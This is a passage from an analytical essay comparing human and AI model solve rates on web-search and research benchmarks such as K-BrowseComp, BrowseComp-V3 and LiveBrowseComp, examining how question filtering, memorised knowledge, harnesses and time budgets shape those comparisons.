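People now lead models by 37% to 33%, but only because the filter removed most of the questions that models were good at, and people did badly on those questions.

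The 33% in the last row is for a new run. Some of the failures in the run used as the filter were bad luck, but that run scores zero on the surviving questions by construction. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues give no score for GPT-5.4-mini on the machine-written set. Even for other models, a score on filtered questions is hard to interpret, because it depends on how much their weaknesses resemble those of the models used for filtering.

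The surviving K-BrowseComp questions fit the invented example reasonably well. Lee and colleagues labelled each one with the kind of mistake the models made, and 59 of the 100 involved misreading a table, list, database or similar page. In one case, a model reached the right document repository but reported the wrong file size. A person who finds that page can probably read the number off it.

The filter may not be the only reason people did better on this set. The second test ensured that a single page contained enough to answer each question, so one lucky search might lead someone directly to the answer. The subjects also differ. Entertainment and media make up 36.3% of the human-written questions but 9.0% of the machine-written ones, while science, technology and academia make up 6.7% and 33.0%, respectively. Testing people on the rejected drafts would separate the filter's effect from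 these others, but Lee and colleagues tested people only on the questions that were kept.

Every other study here also selected questions by model failure to some extent. OpenAI kept BrowseComp questions that its early-2025 models had failed. Contributors to K-BrowseComp's human-written set could choose to test the difficulty of their drafts on web-enabled models. Wang and colleagues used a much weaker rule, dropping a question only if all six of their test models could answer it.

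Selecting questions that people fail has the opposite effect. BrowseComp's ten-minute check removed questions that people found easy, which lowered the human score and may have barely changed the models' scores. The gap between human and model scores on BrowseComp therefore reflects one filter against people and another against models, and there is no obvious way to work out which was stricter. The filter against models is also less effective now, because GPT-6 Astra usually answers the questions that an early version of Deep Research got wrong, while the filter against people is presumably as strict as ever.

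### Ten search calls or twenty

GPT-5.5's lead over people on K-BrowseComp might have been even larger if it had been allowed more than ten searches. Its search records are weak evidence for this. On the human-written questions, it used an average of 7.09 searches when it was right and 9.21 when it was wrong. Because the limit was ten, the 9.21 average means it used all ten searches on at least a fifth of the questions it got wrong. It may have been about to solve some of these, but it may have had no chance on others, since a searcher who is lost also tends to keep searching.

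To test whether the ten-call limit mattered, Lee and colleagues reran two other models with a limit of twenty calls on a fixed sample of 100 questions, 80 human-written and 20 machine-written. They also tried a different search engine with the original limit.

| Model | Ten calls | Twenty calls | Ten calls, other search engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 29% | 28% | 17% |
| K-EXAONE-236B-A23B | 12% | 16% | 15% |

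Doubling the calls made little difference to either model. K-EXAONE's gain of four questions could be due to chance. Even if the extra calls had turned four failures into successes and no successes into failures, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125. Changing the search engine lowered Gemma's score by 12 percentage points, a larger effect than the extra calls had on either model.

Lee and colleagues think many models fail after finding useful pages. One model, asked about a song from a television drama, settled on the wrong drama early and then looked only for evidence about that one. Another question required finding a pop group that met several conditions, and the model looked up each condition separately without checking them all against a single list of groups. More searches won't fix mistakes like these unless the model detects them.

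The result may not hold for GPT-5.5, which solved far more questions than either model in the test. A stronger model might make better use of the extra calls. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show that ten calls are enough.

### BrowseComp-V3, where people did better

*BrowseComp-V3* (2026) gave people the same thirty minutes per question and got the opposite result. Its 300 questions combine text with images, and answering one may require recognising something in a photograph, finding a page about it and comparing it with a second picture. The participants had PhD-level expertise and worked alone with an ordinary web browser. They could stop early if they did not expect to reach a reliable answer. Their solve rate was 68.03%. The best model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, scored 39.13% through OpenAI's website with its strongest reasoning setting.

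The gap is too wide to be due to chance. The scores by subject imply that people solved 204 questions and the model solved 117, and McNemar's χ² would be at least 27 regardless of how many questions both solved.

The benchmark also divides each question into sub-goals and measures the share that a solver achieves. People achieved 82.93% of the sub-goals and GPT-5.2-Thinking achieved 66.05%. The model came closer to people on sub-goals than on whole questions, as expected if missing a single sub-goal is enough to make the answer wrong.

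Taken alone, K-BrowseComp might suggest that models search better than people under a thirty-minute limit, while BrowseComp-V3 might suggest the opposite. At least four differences between the studies could explain this.

#### Participants

People with PhD-level training may search better than K-BrowseComp's four participants, about whom little is known except that they are native Korean speakers, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 15% and 68%. BrowseComp's participants had experience writing such questions and had two hours for each, four times as long as K-BrowseComp's, yet they matched the reference answer on only about 25% of questions. EvoBrowseComp's evaluators also had two hours and did no better. On K-BrowseComp, the same four people scored 3% on one set of questions and 27% on the other, which suggests that the choice of questions can matter a great deal.

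The time limit also can't be the main explanation, because people solved a much larger share of BrowseComp-V3 questions with thirty minutes for each than other people solved of BrowseComp or EvoBrowseComp questions with two hours for each.

#### Images

Images are the most visible difference, and they probably hurt the models. *BrowseComp-V3* sorts the errors of four models by cause, and the largest groups are failures to perceive something in an image or to locate the relevant part of it. People had more trouble searching through text, so a benchmark full of photographs would favor people.

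The results by type of image task are less clear. GPT-5.2 achieved 62% of the sub-goals on the easiest type, which needs one region of an image, 55% on the next, which needs several regions, and 58% on the hardest, which needs several images. If combining visual evidence were what held the model back, one would expect its score to fall more steeply and not to rise slightly on the hardest type.

People can also beat models on tasks that don't involve images. *AGORA* (2026) uses questions about collections of workplace documents. Graduate researchers answered 82.5% of 40 questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the strongest model on the same questions, and both used the same text-search tool. But the researchers searched a fixed collection of files that contained the answer, which spared them most of the work of finding the right page on the open web. The result could be explained just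 as well by people doing better when there is less to search through.

#### Selection of questions

BrowseComp-V3 had people retrace the intended search for its questions to confirm that it worked. It used strong models to remove questions that were too easy but, unlike OpenAI's BrowseComp, kept questions that people could answer quickly. Both choices favour people in the comparison with models.

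K-BrowseComp's filtered, machine-written questions give some idea of how much a filter against models can do. GPT-5.5 led people by 14 questions out of 30 on the human-written set and still led by 3 out of 30 on the filtered set. That is a large drop, even allowing for the other differences between the sets. BrowseComp-V3's filter may have been stricter relative to the model tested, because it used models the paper described as state-of-the-art. K-BrowseComp filtered with two small, fast models and then tested the much stronger GPT-5.5.

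The length of the search also seems to matter. On BrowseComp-V3, the human success rate fell sharply as questions required more steps, while the models' rates fell more gently. *BrowseComp-V3* attributes the difference to the models' memorised knowledge, which could let them skip steps. A deadline could produce the same pattern, because a person with thirty minutes may finish a short search but run out of time on a long one. Under either explanation, a benchmark with longer searches would favour models. K-BrowseComp's human-written questions all need at least four steps or four separate conditions, and their writers had to make sure that no page about the answer could reveal it.

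#### Harness and model

BrowseComp-V3 tests GPT-5.2 both on OpenAI's website and in OmniSeeker, the paper's own harness, which has tools for searching text and images and a limit of 20 rounds. Comparing the two results gives a rough check on the harness.

| Subject | People | GPT-5.2-Thinking, OpenAI's website | GPT-5.2, OmniSeeker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 72% | 26% | 50% |
| Technology | 70% | 48% | 28% |
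| Society | 73% | 39% | 33% |
| Culture | 68% | 37% | 33% |
| Life | 54% | 46% | 38% |
| All | 68% | 39% | 36% |

The totals are close, but the science score nearly doubled in OmniSeeker while the technology score fell by 20 percentage points. Each of those subjects has only 50 questions, so some of the change is noise. Still, the two harnesses seem to have been good at different questions. Taking the better harness for each subject raises the model's total to 43%, still 25 percentage points below the human solve rate. A bad choice between these two harnesses can't explain that gap, although both may share a weakness that a third would avoid.

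Limits inside a harness can lower scores by more than that. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 16.5% on EvoBrowseComp's English questions at its maximum reasoning setting and 34.5% at a lower one. At the maximum setting, it exceeded the limit of 40 tool calls on 75.5% of the questions. OmniSeeker's limit of 20 rounds could have had a similar effect on some models, but it did not apply to the 39.13% result, which came from OpenAI's website.

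The models were also released at different times, GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and newer models have since replaced both. On the original BrowseComp, Steel.dev lists 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, and 84.4% for GPT-5.5. An improvement of 6.5 percentage points would not close a gap of 29 points on BrowseComp-V3, though models may have improved faster on images than on text.

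The selection of questions is the best supported of the four explanations, because it can account for both the low human scores on the other benchmarks and the high one here. Images probably lowered the models' scores further. It is hard to judge how much the participants mattered, because no group of people attempted both K-BrowseComp and BrowseComp-V3. Giving the same people questions from both, in random order and under the same time limit, would show how much of the difference between 15% and 68% comes from the questions and how much from the people.

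## Using human solve rates to match the difficulty of two benchmarks

Giving the same people questions from two benchmarks can also help explain why models score differently on them. If models do worse on a new benchmark than on an old one, the new questions may be harder. If people do equally well on both, that explanation is less likely, and researchers can look for a cause that affects only models. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) uses people as this kind of control and argues that models' high scores on BrowseComp come partly from what the models already know.

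### Answers that models know before they search

To find out how much models already knew, the researchers gave six models four attempts at each question without any search tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. Kimi-K2.6 reached 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, a similar benchmark in Chinese.

These closed-book scores are pass@4, so they can overstate a model's accuracy on a single attempt. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. Its average accuracy over those attempts could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each of those questions right only once, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time. It also had the highest closed-book score in the study. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a chart of nine models whose closed-book scores on BrowseComp range from 11% to 44.5%.

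With tools, MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 rose 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. MiniMax M2.5 could answer more than twice as many questions without searching, so the similar final scores don't mean the two models searched equally well.

A model may answer a question correctly closed-book without having memorised it. For example, a model that has read widely about Baltic ports might guess the librarian's name from a few of the clues. Keeping leaked copies of a benchmark out of the training data would therefore not solve the problem.

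*LiveBrowseComp* also tested how models perform when search can't help. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, is a version of BrowseComp that uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* deleted every document in it that supported a correct answer and left the search tool working. Average pass@4 across six models was 26.1% with no tools but only 6.2% with the search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But dropping a guess after finding no support for it may be sensible. Models were also told to commit to their best guess when working without tools, but to do rigorous, cross-checked research when using search.

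### Questions about the previous 90 days

LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, and each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. They took starting points for the questions from six constantly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. They removed prominent events, which models might learn about quickly, and facts that could still change, such as box-office totals. One question began with an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. The question writer described the two production companies, the theme of diaspora and the artist who directed and performed, and asked for the documentary's title.

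Before writing anything, each writer attempted ten BrowseComp questions using only web search. They had to solve at least two, and could give up on a question only after spending at least two hours on it. Anyone who solved exactly two therefore spent at least 16 hours on the other eight. This taught writers how hard a BrowseComp question feels, but it was a fairly loose test of skill. A person with a 30% chance of solving each question would pass 85% of the time, and a person with a 10% chance would pass 26% of the time.

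Other people then checked the evidence for each question and tried to answer it from pages older than 90 days. They also looked for alternative answers among the guesses of four models, from eight attempts each. If an alternative answer met every condition in the question, the researchers removed the question as ambiguous. None of these steps removed a question because a model had solved it, so the kind of filter that K-BrowseComp used on its machine-written questions can't explain low model scores here.

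However, the researchers did test each question on three people who had not written it, and they dropped the question if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. If each person independently has a chance p of solving it in that time, the question survives with probability (1 − p)³.

| Chance that one person solves it in 30 minutes | Chance that it survives three people |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 86% |
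| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

The filter removes most easy questions but not all of them. Suppose that 20% of people can solve each question in one half of the drafts within 30 minutes, and 50% can solve each question in the other half. About a fifth of the questions that pass the filter will come from the easier half, and a new person will solve 26% of the questions that pass within 30 minutes, compared with 35% of all the drafts.

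BrowseComp's filter was weaker than LiveBrowseComp's because it relied on one person working for ten minutes. With different filters and writers, the two benchmarks could easily differ in difficulty, even though LiveBrowseComp's writers had trained on BrowseComp, so the researchers had to test people on both.

### Equal human scores, lower model scores

A separate group of people attempted questions from both benchmarks using only web search. As in the writers' training, they had to search for at least two hours before giving up on a question. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions.

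The researchers also tested eleven models on both benchmarks, allowing up to 250 steps per question. Every model scored lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, by 13.8 to 35.8 percentage points, with an average drop of 28.6 points. GPT 5.4, for example, fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp, so the models could answer almost none of the new questions from memory.

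If memory explains the fall, it should be larger for models that answered more questions correctly from memory. The closed-book scores below are for the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp.

| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 | BrowseComp, avg@4 | LiveBrowseComp, avg@4 | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
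| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |

The pattern is weak. MiniMax M2.5 could answer about twice as many questions from memory as the other models, but its accuracy fell only slightly more than average. GLM 5.1 fell by 34.1 points but could answer only 23.3% of the questions from memory, even with four attempts, so losing those answers can't explain its whole fall. Partial knowledge might explain the rest, because a model that can't name the librarian may still know which three ports to check, and a closed-book test doesn't measure that. The new questions may also be harder for models for reasons unrelated to memory.

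*LiveBrowseComp* reports that the models' rankings also changed, as they would if some models relied on memory more than others. The rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order) is 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. Most of the change comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp with 51.4% but sixth on LiveBrowseComp with 37.6%. Recalculating from the published scores gives a correlation of 0.77 with this model and 0.92 without it.

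DeepSeek v3.2's rise may not reflect better searching. EvoBrowseComp lists the same BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH scores for the model as LiveBrowseComp does, and it took them from developers' reports. If LiveBrowseComp did the same, the model's small fall is a comparison between two different harnesses. On EvoBrowseComp's English questions, which also rely on recent facts, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 23.0% to GLM 5.0's 39.2%, whereas on LiveBrowseComp it beat GLM 5.0 by nine points.

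Models also score lower on EvoBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, by 22.8 points for GLM 5.0 and 27.0 for Qwen3.5-397B. But the six people who solved 22% of EvoBrowseComp's questions did not attempt any from BrowseComp, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from harder questions. LiveBrowseComp's human comparison was meant to resolve this uncertainty.

### How many questions the human comparison needs

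*LiveBrowseComp* does not state how many people took part in the comparison or how many questions they attempted. Without those numbers, readers can't put error bars on 30% and 31%. They can only work out how large the study would have to be to reach a given precision.

For two solve rates near 30%, each based on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

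| Questions from each benchmark | Margin of error on the difference |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 28 points |
| 50 | 18 points |
| 161 | 10 points |
| 335 | 7 points |

Estimating the difference in human solve rates to within 10 percentage points takes about 160 questions from each benchmark. People would spend about 450 hours on the questions they fail to solve.

The precision needed depends on the claim. Suppose GPT 5.4's accuracy fell only because the questions were harder, not because of memory. Its odds of success fell by a factor of 3.4, from 2.58 (72.1 to 27.9) to 0.76. In the simplest model from item response theory, harder questions divide everyone's odds by the same factor, so the human solve rate would fall from 30% to about 11%. About 50 questions from each benchmark would be just enough to rule out a drop of that size. A 10-point drop in the human solve rate would be harder to rule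 out, and by the same calculation would account for 12 of GPT 5.4's 29 points.

Similar solve rates don't show that two benchmarks are equally hard, because a small study will often miss a real difference. To test for equal difficulty, statisticians use an equivalence test, in which they choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* applies this method to different versions of an exam. If the two benchmarks were truly equal and the limit were 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 360 questions from each for an 80% chance of passing the test, but LiveBrowseComp has only 335.

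Using the same people for both benchmarks helps because, if everyone attempts equal numbers of questions from each, differences in skill between people mostly cancel out. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, calls this the single-group design. However, people may improve with practice or get tired, which would bias the comparison if one benchmark always came first. A counterbalanced design avoids this by having half the people start with each benchmark. *LiveBrowseComp* does not report the order it used.

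An earlier study with the same purpose did report its sample. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems that models might have memorised. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one. Readers can use these results to estimate how rough the match is. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the true average for the new set could be anywhere from about half a problem lower to one problem higher than for the old set.

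### Do people answer from memory?

Even a perfect match between the human scores would not show that memory caused the models' fall in accuracy. That conclusion also assumes that people don't answer BrowseComp questions from memory, that questions equally hard for people to search are equally hard for models, and that models can reach recent pages as easily as old ones.

The safest assumption is that people do not already know the answers. Few people know such obscure facts, and the researchers could check by asking participants to guess before they search. If people did remember some of the older facts, this would slightly raise their solve rate on BrowseComp. Equal solve rates would then mean that LiveBrowseComp's searches are slightly easier than BrowseComp's, which would make the models' drop in accuracy on LiveBrowseComp more striking.

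Leaked answers are a separate problem, because a model can find them during the test without having memorised anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such leaks on six sets of medical questions. On one older set, a search agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from the web. The leaks raised scores by up to 4%. BrowseComp had been public for a year when LiveBrowseComp appeared, so leaks could have raised scores on BrowseComp alone. But they probably account for little of a 29-point fall, because when Anthropic corrected for unintended routes to the answer, Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score dropped by only a quarter of a point.

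### Does equal difficulty for people mean equal difficulty for models?

This assumption is much less secure. Educational testers make a similar one when they link the scores of two exams. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, write that when two tests are not interchangeable, the link between their scores may differ from one population to another. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* quotes their warning that the calculations still work in such cases and the data rarely reveal a problem. LiveBrowseComp applies a link established with people to language models, which differ from people far more than groups of pupils differ from each other.

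People and models partly agree on what is hard. *HUME* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 language tasks, and *RIDE* (2025) found one of −0.52 between people's difficulty ratings for mathematics problems and models' accuracy on them. The agreement can be much weaker. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of the datasets it examined. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed.

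Averaging over a benchmark's hundreds of questions largely cancels out random mismatches between human and model difficulty on single questions, but not a systematic difference between two sets of questions. On K-BrowseComp, people did better on the machine-written questions, while GPT-5.5 did better on the human-written ones. Matching those two sets by human solve rate would have made their difficulty for the model less similar.

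Such a match can fail, as it did for the image benchmark ImageNet. In 2019, researchers built a new version of its test set, ImageNet-v2, and matched the images by how often people agreed with each label. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to noise in the human ratings. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and look like a match, but more flips would reveal the difference. When they collected new ratings, people agreed with the label 85.2% of the time for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference reduced one estimate of the drop in model accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6.

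LiveBrowseComp largely avoids this mistake. Some of its questions survived the 30-minute filter only because three people were unlucky, but a new group then attempted the questions, so that bad luck did not carry over to the new results. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, may be more exposed. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) divided the puzzles into sets whose average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. The full study had 407 participants and 13,405 attempts, but only two to ten people attempted each puzzle. The researchers also used the same attempts both to form the sets and to measure how well they matched.

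New ratings can't reveal a difference that affects only models. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the drop in model accuracy on ImageNet-v2 to images that show more than one object. A person asked whether a picture contains a throne will correctly say yes, but a model that names the king instead gets no credit. Recent facts might put models at a similar disadvantage. A model may disregard a page about a film that isn't in its training data, or treat the last tournament in that data as the latest one. Either error would lower its score on LiveBrowseComp without affecting people's scores.

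Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption without relying on people. They ran two language models that were released before GSM8k, and so could not have memorised it, and found that the models performed about equally well on the old and new problems. This test wouldn't work for BrowseComp, because its facts are old enough that any capable model will have read about some of them. The nearest substitute would be to compare a model's accuracy on LiveBrowseComp with its accuracy on only those BrowseComp questions it fails in every closed-book attempt. Those questions may be unusually obscure, so if the model still did much better on them than on LiveBrowseComp, that would be strong evidence that recall of whole answers isn't the main cause of the fall.

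### Can models reach recent pages as easily as old ones?

A page that is a few weeks old may have few links to it, and a search engine may rank it low or miss it. That would make LiveBrowseComp harder for people as well as models, so comparing human solve rates partly controls for it.

Matching on human solve rates controls less well for differences between a browser and a model's tools. The models received up to ten results per search from a single provider, which *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges as a limitation, and a second tool fetched pages and summarised them. Many of the questions start from databases. A person can open an earthquake catalogue, enter a range of dates and sort by depth, but a tool that fetches pages may not be able to fill in the form. If older events are more likely to have ordinary articles about them, this limitation would hurt models mainly on the recent questions.

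The advantage of using recent facts also shrinks as developers train models on newer text. Models available in early 2026 scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp in closed-book tests, but later models may score higher. Wang and colleagues plan to update EvoBrowseComp every year by running the best available models without tools, removing the questions that most of them answer correctly, and writing new ones. Each update would need its own human comparison, because the new questions might be harder or easier than the ones they replace.

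A more direct test of memory would change only the dates of the events. The same writers could write questions about 2015 events drawn from the same databases and apply the same filters. If people did equally well on the 2015 and 2026 questions but models did much better on the 2015 ones, differences in style, subject or filtering could not explain the gap. Saving the relevant pages for both years in one fixed collection, like the one Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus, would also remove differences in indexing.

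## What changes when the time or search budget changes

Each human study so far used one time limit, so none shows what people would have scored under another. The cleanest test would be to give comparable people the same tasks under several limits. None of the search benchmarks here has done that, but three studies set very different conditions: 12 minutes, no limit, and five minutes. Studies of research and engineering work have also compared agents, and in two cases human experts, over much longer budgets.

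### Twelve minutes on VeriWeb

*VeriWeb* (2025) presents 302 web research tasks with multi-part answers. One task asks which is the earliest known warship to sink on its maiden voyage, in which years it sank and was salvaged, where it lies, which museum displays it, and what the museum calls an anchor-related artifact in its collection. The success rate counts only fully correct answers. The completion rate is the share of items in an answer that are correct.

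Paid annotators produced the reference answers in sessions of one to two hours. Two teams reviewed each answer, and the annotator then revised it. Because people wrote all the answers, *VeriWeb* expects human performance without a time limit to be very close to 100%, but does not measure it. The annotators had more help than an ordinary searcher. They worked from a list of search steps, they could rewrite steps that didn't work, and reviewers caught some of their mistakes but missed others. An intermediate answer in the warship task gives 1906 as the year the Lusitania sank, but the ship was launched that year and sank in 1915. The final answer (the Vasa) is unaffected, but a similar mistake in a final answer would make an accurate searcher fail the task.

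The researchers measured human performance under a time limit by giving five new annotators 12 minutes per task, roughly how long OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents typically take. The 50 tasks included ten from each of five difficulty levels. The annotators completed none of them in full, so the table compares completion rates.

| Solver | Minutes per task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
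| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12 (limit) | 47% | 40% | 15% | 6% | 1% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | about 12 | 93% | 47% | 24% | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| o4-mini, deep research | about 12 | 63% | 34% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-5 with a search tool | about 4 | 80% | 58% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-5 operating a browser | about 10 | 34% | 35% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 15% |
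| GPT-5 in a multi-agent system | about 40 | 17% | 15% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

All four deep research agents averaged higher than people, though o4-mini's lead was less than a point. Of the ten browser-operating agents, which had about the same time, two averaged higher than people, one tied and seven averaged lower. GPT-5 did best in the fastest of its three harnesses and worst in the slowest, so a similar running time doesn't make two agents comparable, let alone an agent and a person.

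The levels also affect the comparison, because the researchers defined them by the agents' results. Level 1 contains the tasks that at least one agent completed in full, which favours agents. On the other four levels, the deep research agents average between 12.5% and 19.5% and people average 15.5%, but this comparison favours people because it excludes every task that an agent completed. People's scores fall from level to level in the same order as the agents', although the researchers didn't use human results to set the levels, so people and agents seem to find many of the same tasks hard.

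People succeeded in none of 50 attempts, so the 95% Wilson interval for the human success rate is 0% to 7%. Twelve minutes is clearly too short for these tasks. But people found almost half the items on Level 1 in that time, so they were making progress and might have finished a fair number of tasks in an hour. Time alone can't explain the gap between the measured 0% and the expected 100%, because the two figures describe different people with different amounts of help.

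### No time limit on WideSearch

Removing the time limit does not guarantee a high human score. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave people as long as they wanted, and most of them still failed. Each of the benchmark's 200 questions requires a table of facts from the web, and a table succeeds only if it matches the reference completely. One question covers every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025, with each concert's date, name, country, city and venue. Its reference table has 533 rows.

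Ten people attempted two questions each. They could use any tool, including AI assistants, and stopped when they were confident that their answer was complete. Four of the 20 tables were perfect (20%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 42%). Yet the same tables scored 82.4% on item-level F1, which gives credit for each correct cell. F1 combines precision, the share of submitted cells that are right, with recall, the share of reference cells that the person found:

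F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference table has 100 cells and someone submits 90, of which 80 are right. Precision is 80/90 and recall is 80/100, which gives an F1 of 84%, but the submitted table scores zero under the strict rule.

Getting every cell right is very hard in tables this large. The reference tables average 939 cells for the English questions and 2,001 for the Chinese ones. Someone with an independent 99.8% chance of getting each cell right would produce a perfect 939-cell table in only 15% of attempts.

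The 20% therefore reflects the scoring rule much more than a shortage of time. But a slightly more lenient rule might not have raised it much. Assuming the four perfect tables each scored 100% on F1, the other 16 averaged 78%, so people were often confident in tables with quite large gaps or errors.

Extra attempts had a similarly uneven effect on a model's scores. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times per question and kept its best score. Item-level F1 rose to nearly 80%, but the share of questions with at least one perfect table stayed below 20%. These figures overstate what the model could achieve in practice, because picking the best of 128 tables requires the reference answers.

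In a separate study, thirty people worked on 100 of the questions with ample time, averaging 2.33 hours and 44 web pages per question. Two people completed each question independently, and the researchers kept only the more accurate person's data. This could overstate the typical time if careful people take longer, or understate it if more accurate people search faster. The researchers had also dropped any question that an annotator finished in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten pages, which pushes the average up.

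The 2.33 hours is also not the time it takes to succeed. If each person had a 20% chance of producing a perfect table, at least one of two people would produce one for only 36% of questions, so most of the recorded times would belong to tables with mistakes. *WideSearch* gives a success rate of nearly 100% in its abstract for several people who cross-check each other's work and have enough time. That process produced the reference tables, and the rate, like VeriWeb's 100%, is what a team is expected to achieve.

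### A five-minute limit without blank answers

People don't always leave questions blank when the time limit is short. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 300 questions about tiny details in crowded images, such as the title of one book on a packed shelf. Three people from a pool of 12 answered each question, and they could zoom and pan freely. They had up to five minutes per question, after which they could submit a best guess or set the question aside. They took 3 minutes 17 seconds on average and set no questions aside.

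On K-BrowseComp, by contrast, people left 44 of 60 questions blank after thirty minutes. Searching an image is a more bounded task than searching the web, so most people on VisualNeedle probably finished looking before the limit. But the lack of blanks doesn't prove this, because anyone who ran out of time could guess. The results don't distinguish a wrong guess at five minutes from a confident mistake at two, and neither does the average time. Chen and colleagues logged the time of every answer, so they could check whether the wrong answers cluster at the limit.

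The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 56.00%. The majority vote of the three people scored 63.00%, and at least one of them was right on 74.67% of questions. Neither human figure is the success rate of one person, but together they put bounds on that rate. If the vote is correct only when at least two people are right, then two or three people were right on 189 questions and exactly one was right on 35. The three people therefore gave between 413 and 602 correct answers out of 900, or 46% to 67%, so a typical person could have scored anywhere from ten points below Gemini to eleven points above it.

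Models could zoom in up to 100 times per question, but few came close to that limit. Gemini averaged 3.7 crops. GPT-5.4 averaged 11.1 but scored only 31.22%, even though it viewed a crop containing the whole target about as often as Gemini did (77% of runs, compared with Gemini's 78%). In those runs, GPT-5.4 made nearly ten more crops after first viewing the whole target, while Gemini made two. A larger budget is unlikely to help a model that has already viewed the target but can't read it correctly.

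### Experts and agents over longer budgets

RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts and AI agents at several time budgets on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Each solution earns a score, which further work can raise. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents improved quickly and then stalled, while the experts started more slowly but kept improving.

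That result is for models from 2024. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested newer models on eight AI research tasks, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, and the same AI coding agent does the programming for everyone. At least two of 24 experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt became the baseline.

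The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much processor time two solvers need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker run. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model passes that score at hour 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically matched the best expert in less than half the processor time.

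RE-Bench found the opposite at long budgets, and part of the reason for the difference seems to be that newer models keep making progress for longer. Older models such as o1 often improved little on their first solution. Among later models, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving after hour 30, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, and TasteVal removes most of the programming. TasteVal's tasks also give quick and reliable feedback, which much real research does not.

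TasteVal compares the best of several people with the model's average over six runs, which favors the humans. The experts also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field beforehand, which the budget does not count. The model benefits too, because the processor budget does not count its thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no change. Total cost rose by 53%.

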